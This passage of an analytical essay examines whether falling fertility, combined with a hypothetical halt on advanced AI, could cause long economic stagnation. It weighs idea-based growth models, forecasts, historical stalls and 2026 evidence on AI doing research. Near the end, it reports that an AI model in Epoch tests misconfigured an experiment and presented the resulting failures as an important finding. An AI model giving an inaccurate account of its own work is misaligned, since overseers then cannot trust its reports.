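A return to replacement fertility would stop the decline but not reverse it. In the projections, a recovery that begins in 2125 leads to a stable population of about 8 billion. If it begins in 2175, the population settles between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had fallen. The world would then need fertility above replacement for several generations to return to its former population.

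Such a recovery would be unprecedented. Geruso and Spears, in *With a Whimper*, found no population that had fallen to low fertility and then returned to rates high enough to prevent a long-term decline. Fertility in several European countries fell below replacement in the 1930s and rose again in the post-war baby boom, but the boom ended within a generation. Geruso and Spears also know of no policy that reliably produces large, lasting increases in fertility. They cite a forecast by the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90 percent chance of fertility below replacement in 2300. That is a lot of confidence for such a distant date, since widespread low fertility is only about fifty years old.

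Geruso and Spears worry that humanity could become so small that it would be wiped out by a disaster a larger population would survive. They suggest 10 million births a year as a rough threshold for this danger, compared with about 140 million births in 2022. Annual births were last as low as 10 million around 800 BCE.

At that mark, however, there could be more than half a billion people, roughly as many as were alive in 1500. A population that size would be hard to wipe out, but it might have more trouble maintaining a complex economy, particularly because so many people would be old. With 1.2 births per woman, there would eventually be about 150 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. Geruso and Spears admit they do not know whether a much smaller population could keep a modern economy running.

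### Whether scarce workers speed up technology

When workers are scarce, firms have more reason to invest in machines, so lower birth rates might speed up technological progress. The best evidence for this view is *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), which compares birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020, when people born around 1950 were of working age. The comparison adjusts for each country's initial income and the size of its younger and older working-age populations.

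One fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26 percent more output per working-age adult by 2020, or almost half a percentage point of extra growth a year. Countries with lower birth rates had fewer workers but about the same total output. Their total factor productivity also grew faster, and more of their patents were in computing and related technologies. Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect on wages across 722 local labour markets in the United States.

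They also looked at deaths in the Second World War in 31 countries to separate the effect of having fewer young workers from that of having fewer people. Military deaths fell mostly on young men, while civilian deaths were spread across all ages. Output per person in 1985 was higher in countries that lost more soldiers, which suggests that a shortage of young workers encouraged the use of machines. It was lower in countries that lost more civilians, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out that civilian deaths had no effect.

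The economics blogger Noah Smith points out that the main result across countries nearly disappears once Acemoglu and colleagues account for education, urbanisation and world region together. The estimated effect falls by more than four fifths, and they can no longer distinguish it from zero. The American result holds up better, at about half its original size. Smith suspects that it partly reflects talented people moving to coastal cities such as Boston and San Francisco, which happened to have low birth rates in 1940.

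Smith also quotes Fernández-Villaverde's objection that the data include no fertility rates close to today's lowest. After a century of decline, about 40 percent of the population remains at 1.56 births per woman, but only 3.5 percent at 0.75. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn against assuming that the past pattern will hold under much faster ageing and population decline.

More fundamentally, comparisons between countries cannot test the ceiling. A country with few births can still use ideas from everywhere else, as Denmark uses medicines developed in the United States. In Jones's argument, the total population of all the countries that produce ideas determines how fast their shared stock of knowledge grows. If every country had fewer researchers, that stock would grow more slowly for all of them, and comparing them would not reveal the loss.

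Both findings can be right, because a labour shortage may push firms to adopt better machines while the world produces fewer ideas. The shortage could postpone the ceiling by drawing more effort into invention, but could not remove it unless the new machines eventually took over research.

### Climate, resources and the case for fewer people

Even if fewer people means less technology, the environmental benefits might outweigh the loss. *A Quantitative Assessment of the Climate Benefits and Economic Costs* (Kuruc, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) examines this trade-off by adding the idea equation and the age structure of the population to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. It compares a shrinking population with one that stays stable because low-fertility countries immediately return to replacement-level fertility.

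Under current climate policies, the stable population raises warming in 2200 only slightly, from 4.20 to 4.26 degrees above pre-industrial levels. Changes in fertility affect population size slowly, so the stable population is only 9.5 percent larger in 2100. By the time the gap is large, each person emits much less carbon than today. After subtracting climate damage, Kuruc and colleagues find that average living standards are 9.7 percent higher with the stable population in 2150 and 26.7 percent higher in 2200.

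The climate result is convincing because it depends mainly on timing. Kuruc and colleagues built Jones's equation into their model, so the economic gains they find are not independent evidence for it. In their model, depopulation affects technology slowly. More people produce more ideas, but by 2200 productivity is only 11.5 percent higher with a stable population than with a shrinking one. Kuruc and colleagues leave out most other environmental harms, including biodiversity loss, so someone who cares a great deal about wildlife could still prefer a smaller population.

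A smaller population would also have more land and minerals per person. Jones doubts that this could replace new ideas, and asks whether a Robinson Crusoe alone on a planet full of resources would be rich. Each person would also inherit more buildings and machines, but these wear out by at least 3 to 5 percent a year, so the amount per person would keep rising only if the population shrank faster than that.

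O'Sullivan's *Two prominent economists talk up population decline* approvingly summarises an essay by the British economist Adair Turner, who thinks that between 1.5 and 2 births per woman are probably better for human welfare than rates above replacement. He expects higher wages for low earners and less strain on the environment. These benefits are plausible for the next few generations, but a sustained rate of 1.5 would shrink the population by more than 60 percent each century. Turner also relies on AI to speed up technological progress, which an AI halt could prevent.

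### Reserves that delay the ceiling

The number of researchers can grow for a long time while the population shrinks, because so few people do research today. Suppose again that the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, technology initially grows by 2 percent a year, and β is 3. If the share of people in research rose by 2 percent a year until it was ten times as high as today, the ceiling would rise from 1.9 to 3.2 times today's technology. Growth would fall below 0.1 percent a year after just over 200 years instead of 130.

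That delay is worthwhile, but the ceiling remains because the share of people in research cannot rise forever. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the extra researchers would be as productive as current ones. With β at 3, doubling the ceiling from 1.9 would take about nine times as much research over the world's entire future.

Talent in poorer countries is a similar reserve. Ideas spread across borders, so growth depends on the total population of the countries that produce them, and this can increase even after the world's population peaks. Kuruc and colleagues mention oral rehydration therapy, a cheap treatment for dehydration from diarrhoea, as an important idea that came from poorer populations. Better schools and laboratories would let many more people in these countries contribute.

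But this reserve of potential researchers is shrinking too. India's fertility has already fallen to about 2.0 children per woman. If poorer countries take several decades to build up their universities and research laboratories, many will have fewer young people to fill them. Sub-Saharan Africa is the main exception, since its population is still growing quickly.

Better education cannot make up for a permanent decline in population either. Jones points out that each generation has to start learning from the beginning. Sixteen years of schooling can make every generation highly skilled, but it is unlikely to keep making each generation more skilled than the last forever.

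### What would remove the ceiling

The ceiling disappears if the number of researchers permanently stops falling. A lasting return to replacement fertility would do this. Jones mentions other possibilities, including AI that produces ideas, an end to death from ageing, and high-fertility groups that grow to outnumber everyone else.

Stabilizing the population would remove the ceiling on technology, but it would not necessarily end stagnation. Suppose the population shrinks by 1 percent a year for about 140 years, until a quarter of it is left, and then remains stable. If β is 3 and technology grows by 2 percent a year today, then when the population stabilizes, technology is about 1.8 times as advanced as it is now and grows by 0.09 percent a year. Over the next three centuries, it improves by only another 22 percent.

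Faster growth can last only if the number of researchers keeps rising. More births or longer lives could add researchers for a while, until the planet runs out of room. AI researchers would need electricity and computer chips, but their number could grow without a larger human population.

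## How likely stagnation is without advanced AI, and how long it would last

Any forecast of stagnation depends on whether those AI researchers arrive. MacAskill's and Lifland's 2022 forecasts differ sevenfold, but their views are much closer assuming an AI halt.

### Forecasts from 2022

In the *End Notes* to his book, MacAskill puts the chance of stagnation this century at 35 percent, faster growth at 30 percent, growth at the recent pace at 25 percent, and a catastrophe that kills billions at 10 percent. He was very unsure of these numbers and expected to disagree with several of them by the time the book came out. His definition of stagnation also includes futures in which growth slows a lot but never stops, so the 35 percent covers more than centuries of near-zero growth.

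Five forecasters from Samotsvety, a group that picks its members mainly for their forecasting scores, gave estimates ranging from 1 to 10 percent. Their combined estimate was 5 percent, the same as Lifland's. Lifland was one of the five, so the group's figure is not an independent check on his.

None of these estimates is current. AI has advanced a great deal since 2022, and MacAskill has shifted his work towards AGI, as he discussed in a later interview with 80,000 Hours.

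### The chance of stagnation under a halt

A successful AI halt would rule out futures in which advanced AI arrives and economic growth accelerates sharply, so the relevant probability is that of stagnation without advanced AI.

Lifland calculates the probability of stagnation without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, using both MacAskill's estimates and his own. He takes MacAskill's probability of transformative AI this century to be roughly 33 percent, the sum of 30 percent for faster growth and 3 percent for an AI takeover. That leaves 67 percent for futures without such AI. If MacAskill's 35 percent chance of stagnation falls entirely within those futures, the probability of stagnation in them is 35/67, or about 52 percent. Lifland gave transformative AI an 80 percent chance by 2100 and stagnation a 5 percent chance, so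 his figure is 5/20, or 25 percent. MacAskill's figure is therefore about twice Lifland's, whereas his overall probability of stagnation is seven times Lifland's.

Part of the remaining dispute is about measurement. Lifland thinks output statistics miss much of what talented people now produce, particularly in software, and that the internet may not yet have had its full effect on the economy. MacAskill thinks the statistics missed even more in the past, such as the value of electric light and running water. Lifland also expects new fields to keep opening up. For example, after OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers quickly found many cheap ways to improve such models.

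MacAskill estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed about level. Lifland accepts the estimate of research effort but finds it plausible that true productivity growth has risen 5- to 50-fold. Even a fivefold rise is hard to believe, because English productivity grew by about 1.7 percent a year between 1810 and 1870, and at five times that rate technology would now double every eight or nine years.

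The 52 and 25 percent figures apply only roughly to a halt. In 2022, a future without advanced AI by 2100 was probably one in which AI had turned out to be very hard to build, and other technologies might well disappoint in such a world too. A halt would stop AI that engineers could otherwise build, and the rest of science might be doing fine. People could also keep using the AI they already had, which is far more capable than anything they had in 2022. Both differences are reasons to lower the figures. However, a strict halt might restrict computer chips and research on algorithms, which many other fields need, and that is a reason to raise them.

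The forecasts also end in 2100, only a couple of decades after the United Nations expects world population to peak. Under a halt, the chance that world output will be growing by less than 1 percent a year by then seems to be between a quarter and a half. Growth close to zero by 2100 seems much less likely, because the world still has so much unused talent. It becomes more likely than not in later centuries if the halt holds and fertility stays below replacement.

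### Two centuries or ten thousand years

MacAskill argues that stagnation could last a very long time on average even if it would probably be fairly short. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he imagines someone who is 90 percent sure that stagnation would last only a couple of centuries and gives 10 percent to ten thousand years. Taking a couple of centuries as 200 years, the average is

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

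The unlikely case contributes 1,000 of those 1,180 years. The average falls to 396 years if the probability of that case is 2 percent, and to 200 if the case is excluded. The result therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. The average is still the right number to use for any harm that builds up year by year.

Lifland expects a stagnation to last 600 years on average, with less than a 2 percent chance that it lasts ten thousand years or more. His typical stagnation is longer than the one in MacAskill's illustration, because even if 2 percent of stagnations lasted ten thousand years, the other 98 percent would have to average about 400 years to bring the overall average to 600.

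Low fertility alone could not cause a stagnation of ten thousand years, because humanity would die out first. *Declining fertility rates* (Managerial Econ, 2023) quotes a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that a population that peaked at 10 billion and then averaged 1.4 births per woman would be extinct after 1,660 years, or after 830 years at one birth per woman. Hanson doesn't expect this to happen. For stagnation to last ten thousand years, the population would have to stop shrinking and still, for some other reason, fail to restart growth.

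A halt also changes how long stagnation is likely to last. In an ordinary stagnation, people might slowly develop advanced AI and use it to end the stagnation. They couldn't do this while a halt stayed in force. But if they lifted the halt after a century or two and had kept the knowledge, they could end the stagnation faster than a society that had never come close to building advanced AI.

### Whether one society could restart growth

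Stagnation would end if a single country restarted sustained progress, since others could copy it. MacAskill thinks one society would probably succeed, because many would be trying different institutions. In the *End Notes*, he expects a culture that restarts growth to emerge eventually even without AGI, though perhaps only after many thousands of years.

The wait for growth to restart depends on how independent the societies are. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 5 percent chance per century of restarting growth. If their chances are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeds in any given century, and the average wait is about 250 years. If they share one culture and succeed or fail together, the chance is 5 percent and the average wait is 2,000 years.

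MacAskill worries that the world is moving towards the second case. He thinks culture is already global to a significant extent, and that a world government could be especially hostile to science. He told 80,000 Hours that apparent cultural convergence is often one powerful culture spreading. For instance, most societies in history allowed polygamy, and monogamy spread partly because European empires imposed it and partly because other countries imitated those empires.

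But he also guessed in that interview that China and other countries would have reached today's technology without Western liberal culture, though perhaps a bit later. If he is right, many kinds of society can do good science, and a global culture would have to change a great deal before every society gave it up.

Lifland puts the probability that the world becomes homogeneous and stays that way for millennia at less than 5 percent. He thinks a stagnant world would lack the technology to enforce conformity. This is less reassuring if a long AI halt requires a world government, as Barnett expects, because such a government could use existing surveillance technology.

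Societies with different institutions can still stall at the same time. Carl Frey, an Oxford professor who wrote *How Progress Ends*, told Chicago Booth that decentralised economies can try a broader range of projects, while mass production needs scale and different institutions. He thinks the United States and China may both be heading for stagnation. According to ECGI's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, he blames entrenched institutions that keep new ideas from changing society.

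A society that wanted to restart growth might also be too small to do it. If growth had faded for lack of researchers, a country with a twentieth of today's researchers would advance today's technology at about a twentieth of the current pace. It could try to raise its population first, but MacAskill notes that the extra people would make it richer only after hundreds of years. Few governments would start such a project for economic reasons.

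Repeated catastrophes could also prolong stagnation by setting societies back whenever they began to recover. Lifland finds this the most plausible way for stagnation to last very long. He thinks the best protection would then be to prevent the catastrophes or build refuges from which people could recover, rather than to keep technology advancing. An AI halt would be only one cause of such stagnation.

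### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson makes a more definite forecast in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He used to expect a fast-growing world, but now expects several centuries of economic decline, with a pause in innovation that starts in about 40 years. He mentions human-level AI as an "off chance" of avoiding it. Those odds look badly out of date, but a halt would remove that chance however large it is.

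The easy innovations run out, but a richer world with better tools can pursue more innovations. *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* argues that these two effects have about cancelled out, since growth has been roughly exponential. On this reasoning, if the economy shrinks to some fraction of its peak, people will find no more than that fraction of the innovations they used to find each year.

One reader objected that innovation would then slow down, not stop. Hanson replies by comparing each year's innovation with everything that has accumulated so far. If innovation is proportional to economic activity, then in an economy that has long grown by 3 percent a year, the latest year accounts for about 3 percent of all innovation to date. If the economy then shrinks by 1 percent a year, that share drops to about 0.4 percent after a century, although the economy is still more than a third of its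 peak size. People would keep inventing things, as the reader says, but progress relative to what they already had would fade much faster than the economy.

This is close to Jones's argument, as Hanson acknowledges, so it is not separate evidence that growth would end. It also has the same gap, since a shrinking economy could move a larger share of its people into research. Hanson's additions mostly concern how innovation would restart. He thinks it would not recover until the economy had regained its former size, and perhaps not even then if people had lost the habit of innovating. Firms in a shrinking market would also have less reason to pay for large factories or to replace complicated old systems.

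Hanson expects the population to recover through insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, much as fertile Christians came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* reports that the Amish grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, doubling about every 16 years. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) estimates a doubling time of 15 to 30 years, even though about a quarter of young people leave the church.

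At those rates, there would be 8 billion Amish 220 to 440 years after 2013. This is not a serious forecast, because farmland would run out and fertility in most religious groups has fallen along with everyone else's. But it shows that a tiny group could undo a global population decline within a few centuries.

More people would not necessarily mean more research. Hanson thinks these groups could resist innovation without losing much, because there would be so little of it, and that they would probably discard many modern values. The people who leave these groups give more reason for hope. If a quarter of each generation left a group that kept doubling, the number joining the wider society would keep doubling too, and some of them would become scientists. But they might also have small families, as others in that society do.

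### The Islamic Golden Age and Song China

Stagnation has lasted for centuries in regions that once led the world, as when science slowed in the Islamic world. The *End Notes* cite the economist Eric Chaney's finding that the share of Islamic books about science fell. A video by A Happier World about MacAskill's chapter on stagnation lists rival explanations for the slowdown, including the Mongol invasions, the Crusades and a cultural turn from science to theology.

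China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) is the other famous case. Its artisans developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and the navigational compass. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that by 1078 China made nearly as much iron as Europe in 1700, though later historians have disputed his figure. Invaders from the north took half the country in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest by 1279.

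Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Li estimated in 2018 that Chinese output per person fluctuated at a high level under the Northern Song and the later Ming dynasty, then declined under the Qing, who ruled until 1912. Meanwhile, the population grew from roughly 100 million to more than 400 million. Farmers fed the extra people partly by clearing land and partly by growing new crops such as maize and sweet potatoes, so technology still improved. In a mostly agricultural economy, better technology could increase the population instead of output per person.

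Both cases show that a stall can long outlast its cause. Neither region regained its technological lead for at least five centuries, and both eventually imported industrial technology that others had developed. This is some evidence against MacAskill's guess that China would have reached today's technology only slightly later on its own. But industrial growth began in Britain and spread from there, which supports his view that one society is enough.

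The two cases are much weaker evidence about global stagnation. A world that had stagnated everywhere could not import railways or vaccines from a more successful neighbour. On the other hand, China and the Islamic world stalled for different reasons from the ones that worry Jones and MacAskill. They had neither modern research laboratories nor populations shrinking because families chose to have few children.

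Earlier bursts of growth at least make it harder to assume that modern growth will continue by itself. In ancient Greece, living standards improved from about 800 to 300 BCE, then levelled off under Macedonian and Roman rule. Historians disagree about the size of this improvement, and MacAskill thinks one well-known estimate is much too high, but the improvement lasted about twice as long as industrial growth has so far.

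### Ways out that need no advanced AI

Several other technologies and policies could make researchers more productive, but a one-off improvement would raise the ceiling on technology surprisingly little. In the earlier example, where the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and β is 3, the ceiling is 1.9 times today's level. If research suddenly became twice as productive and stayed that way, the ceiling would rise to about 2.4 times. A tenfold improvement would raise it to 3.9 times.

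Better research institutions are the least exotic option. Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* (2024) describes a school of thought, which it associates with Thiel, that blames stagnation on avoidable choices such as excessive regulation and fear of risk. To the extent that this is true, governments could fix much of the slowdown without any new technology. But the *End Notes* argue that such reforms would very probably raise the level of technology without permanently changing its growth rate. MacAskill gives the example of a reform that raises growth from 1.5 to 2 percent a year for a century, which he thinks would itself be enormously difficult. People would end up about 63 percent richer than without the reform, which would be a huge benefit, but growth would still fade afterwards.

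Genetic enhancement could do more because people could repeat it each generation. If each generation of researchers were twice as productive as the last, and a generation lasted 30 years, technology could keep growing by about 0.4 percent a year even with the population shrinking by 1 percent a year. Nobody knows how to do anything like this. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by only about 2.5 points on average, given the genetic predictors available then. Better predictors or direct gene editing might achieve much more.

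Human cloning may be closer. Mu-ming Poo, one of the scientists who cloned macaque monkeys, said in 2018 that there was no technical barrier to cloning humans. A country could in principle raise thousands of genetic copies of its best scientists. But the clones would grow up in different circumstances and might not care for science. Copying the best existing researchers also would not produce better ones in each generation. Cloning could keep increasing the number of researchers each year only if people also raised more children.

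Lifland expects some country to break the taboo on human enhancement and cloning for the chance to become a world power. That is plausible for a government that can wait, since the first enhanced or cloned children would need about 25 years to become researchers, and their discoveries would take longer still to spread through the economy. But a world that had agreed to ban advanced AI out of caution might also ban these technologies.

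Higher birth rates would directly address the shortage of people. Hanson thinks large enough payments to parents would raise birth rates, and that governments could finance the payments with debt at no cost or risk. He is presumably counting on the taxes that the extra children would pay, but "no risk" is too strong, since some of those children would emigrate and all of them would need educating before they paid taxes. He is pessimistic that elites would accept the changes he thinks higher fertility requires, such as earlier marriage and shorter schooling.

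Hungary shows how hard it is to sustain a rise in fertility. It introduced generous loans and tax breaks for families, and fertility rose from about 1.2 births per woman in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021. By 2024 it had fallen back to about 1.4.

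## Whether advanced AI would restart or sustain growth

Advanced AI could do more against stagnation than better institutions or higher birth rates, because people can build computers much faster than they can raise and educate children. But AI that does only part of a researcher's job would mostly postpone stagnation, and as of late 2026 no model can do the whole job.

### Computing power in place of population

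The researchers in the idea equation need not be human. If an AI system can do everything a researcher does, each running copy counts as another researcher, and the number of researchers then depends on computing power instead of births.

If ideas get harder to find as fast as Jones estimates (β of about 3), research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent. A shrinking population cannot sustain that rate for long, but it is modest compared with the growth in chip density, which averaged 35 percent a year for four decades.

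AI could also repair a broken feedback loop. For most of history, better technology let the world feed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. With AI researchers, a richer economy could buy more chips, run more researchers on them and use their ideas to get richer still.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives this as one of three reasons why AI might make economic growth about ten times faster. The other two are that the AI workforce could expand very quickly and that automating many jobs in a short period would itself raise output sharply.

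### Clinical trials and other slow steps

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with five years in the laboratory to find a promising molecule and five years of clinical trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, the drug takes five and a half years. If AI makes the laboratory work instantaneous, the drug still takes five years. In general, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

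1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the time that AI affects and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If f is one half, the whole process can never go more than twice as fast, however large s gets.

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls such steps "weak links". He points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

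The drug example describes a single project whose steps happen in sequence, but research as a whole has more room to speed up because companies can run many trials at once. Fewer trials would also fail if AI designed better molecules. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10 to 30 percent would yield three times as many drugs from the same number of trials.

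Clinical trials could change too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain that people often stop once they have identified trials as the bottleneck, without asking whether computer simulations and different regulations could make testing faster.

### How much of research AI has to take over

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies similar reasoning to research as a whole. It divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. If every task is essential, growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve.

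When machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the tasks that remain. If machines do half the work, there are twice as many people for each remaining task, so research can go up to twice as fast. The table shows how this changes the ceiling on technology if AI takes over a fixed share of the work and then gets no better. It assumes that the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, that technology would grow by 2 percent a year today without AI, and that β is 3.

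| Share of research that AI does | Largest possible speed-up | Ceiling on technology (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 8.4 |
| 100% | No fixed limit | None, unless computing power shrinks |

In this example, advanced AI that does 90 percent of research would cause a boom in which technology doubles in about 12 years. Without AI, it would never double. But growth would fade after the boom, and technology would never quite double a second time.

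Growth can last if AI keeps taking over more of the work. Suppose machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year, and the population grows at rate n. The number of people for each remaining task then grows at θ + n, and technology eventually grows at

g = λ(θ + n)/β

If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, with λ at 1 and β at 3, machines have to take over 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year to keep technology growing by 1 percent. If they take over less than 1 percent, technology again levels off at a ceiling. An AI halt would bring this rate, θ, close to zero, however much research AI had already taken over.

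### When growth would accelerate without limit

*What if we could automate invention?*, an article in the economics newsletter New Things Under the Sun, describes a model in which automating invention makes growth accelerate rapidly only if the automation is complete. If even one essential task still needs people, that task holds research back.

Even fully automating research may not be enough to sustain growth. Suppose machines do all the research, but making goods still requires both machines and human workers, and the population is constant. If a third of income goes to capital, doubling technology eventually lets the economy support about 2.8 times as many machines, because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output further. The economy can therefore run about 2.8 times as many AI researchers.

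Whether that speeds up growth depends on how much harder ideas have become to find. If β is 1, each percentage gain in technology now takes twice as much research, but growth still accelerates. If β is 3, it takes eight times as much, and growth falls to about a third of its earlier rate. Growth accelerates only if β is below 1.5. On Jones's estimate of β, automating research alone would remove the ceiling but would not make growth explode.

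If robots could make goods without people, however, output would rise in proportion to the number of machines, and growth would accelerate at any value of β. The strongest forecasts therefore concern AI that can replace human labour generally, including physical work.

Rapid progress in computing could also change it. Gordon estimates that US total factor productivity rose by about a third between 1970 and 2014. Over the same period, chips became hundreds of thousands of times denser. If computing kept improving at anything like that pace, each doubling of technology would bring far more than 2.8 times as many AI researchers. Chips cannot shrink forever, so this could accelerate growth for a long time but probably not indefinitely.

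### A century in a decade, or less than one percent

Tom Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, world output would increase almost fourteenfold in a decade. Davidson found explosive growth plausible this century if AI could do nearly everything human workers do. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

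The idea equation gives a rough estimate of the research effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. A century of growth at 1 percent a year multiplies technology by about 2.7. With β at 3 and λ at 1, achieving the same gain in ten years requires an average of about 64 times today's research effort. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, it requires more than 500 times as much as today. Computing power could plausibly supply that much thinking, but supplying 500 times as many laboratories or patients for clinical trials would be far harder.

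Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims. They think that none of these decisively rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident it will happen. Land, energy and capital could be hard to expand quickly, and governments might restrict AI severely.

At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He calculated this by multiplying the share of the economy made up of tasks for which firms could profitably use AI (about 4.6 percent) by the expected cost savings on those tasks (about 14 percent).

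Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his inputs come from studies of much weaker models, and he leaves out the possibility that AI will make major scientific discoveries. We can therefore infer little from his estimate about AI that does most of a researcher's work.

Kapoor and colleagues take a middle position. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology advances. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that where mistakes could endanger people, AI comes into use decades after its invention.

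A lag of decades is a good reason to doubt that AI could deliver a century of progress in a decade, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could prevent stagnation, which would take several generations to set in. Hospitals and regulators that need forty years to adapt would still have adapted before technology came close to its ceiling. Preventing stagnation also takes far less growth than an explosion, and even 1 percent a year would be enough. Someone could therefore reject every forecast of explosive growth and still accept that advanced AI is the most likely way to escape stagnation.

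The more serious problem for this argument is a task that AI never learns to do, or that people never allow it to do. What AI did in 2026 is the clearest evidence of which tasks those might be.

### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

AI has begun to produce results in mathematics that experts had sought for decades. According to OpenAI's *Milestone* page, one of the company's models solved the 80-year-old unit distance problem in May 2026. The problem is to determine how many pairs of points in a flat arrangement can be exactly one unit apart, and the model disproved the main conjecture about the answer.

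OpenAI released many more results from an internal model in October, including proofs that a computer can check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

These results show that AI can discover things people didn't already know. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory. A computer can also check a formal proof with little computation, so AI can make many attempts and keep the one that works.

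Much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers. The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up this research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

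That conclusion is hard to check because METR did not run a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August. If AI had sped up only that part, the whole could have gone no more than 1.35 times as fast. For it to have gone 1.9 times as fast, AI must also have helped a lot with work that people led, or something else, such as more computing power, must have contributed.

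OpenAI's researchers delegate some of their work to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that these agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

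The agents' success also varied greatly by task. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the typical respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. But interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, though they said OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

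An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), cautions that overall progress will probably lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still decided which problems and results to pursue.

### Long tasks and good judgment

Progress looks faster on benchmarks than on everyday research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has a given chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had an even chance of completing new tasks with checkable answers that would take a human expert up to 27 hours.

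At OpenAI, by contrast, agents succeeded about half the time on delegated tasks of two to four hours, about a tenth as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much bigger gap at an 80 percent success rate. Extrapolating METR's trend gives the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's real-world figure of about 12 minutes.

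The 12-minute figure probably exaggerates the models' weakness. If a fifth of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible or badly explained, no model can reach 80 percent success at any task length. But even the more favourable comparison shows that benchmark results overstate how much ordinary research AI can do alone. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge, unlike most jobs.

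Models have particular trouble with judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models have improved at this, though, with the newest reaching a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

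In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on regular work at the research group Epoch AI. The best two met 65 percent of the criteria for human employees. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A competent human researcher would probably have noticed the mistake.

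*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a second round of tests met Epoch's standard for employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. This matters more for growth than their coding errors do, because people would still have to choose promising new questions if AI automated the rest of research. Kapoor and colleagues found something similar when they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

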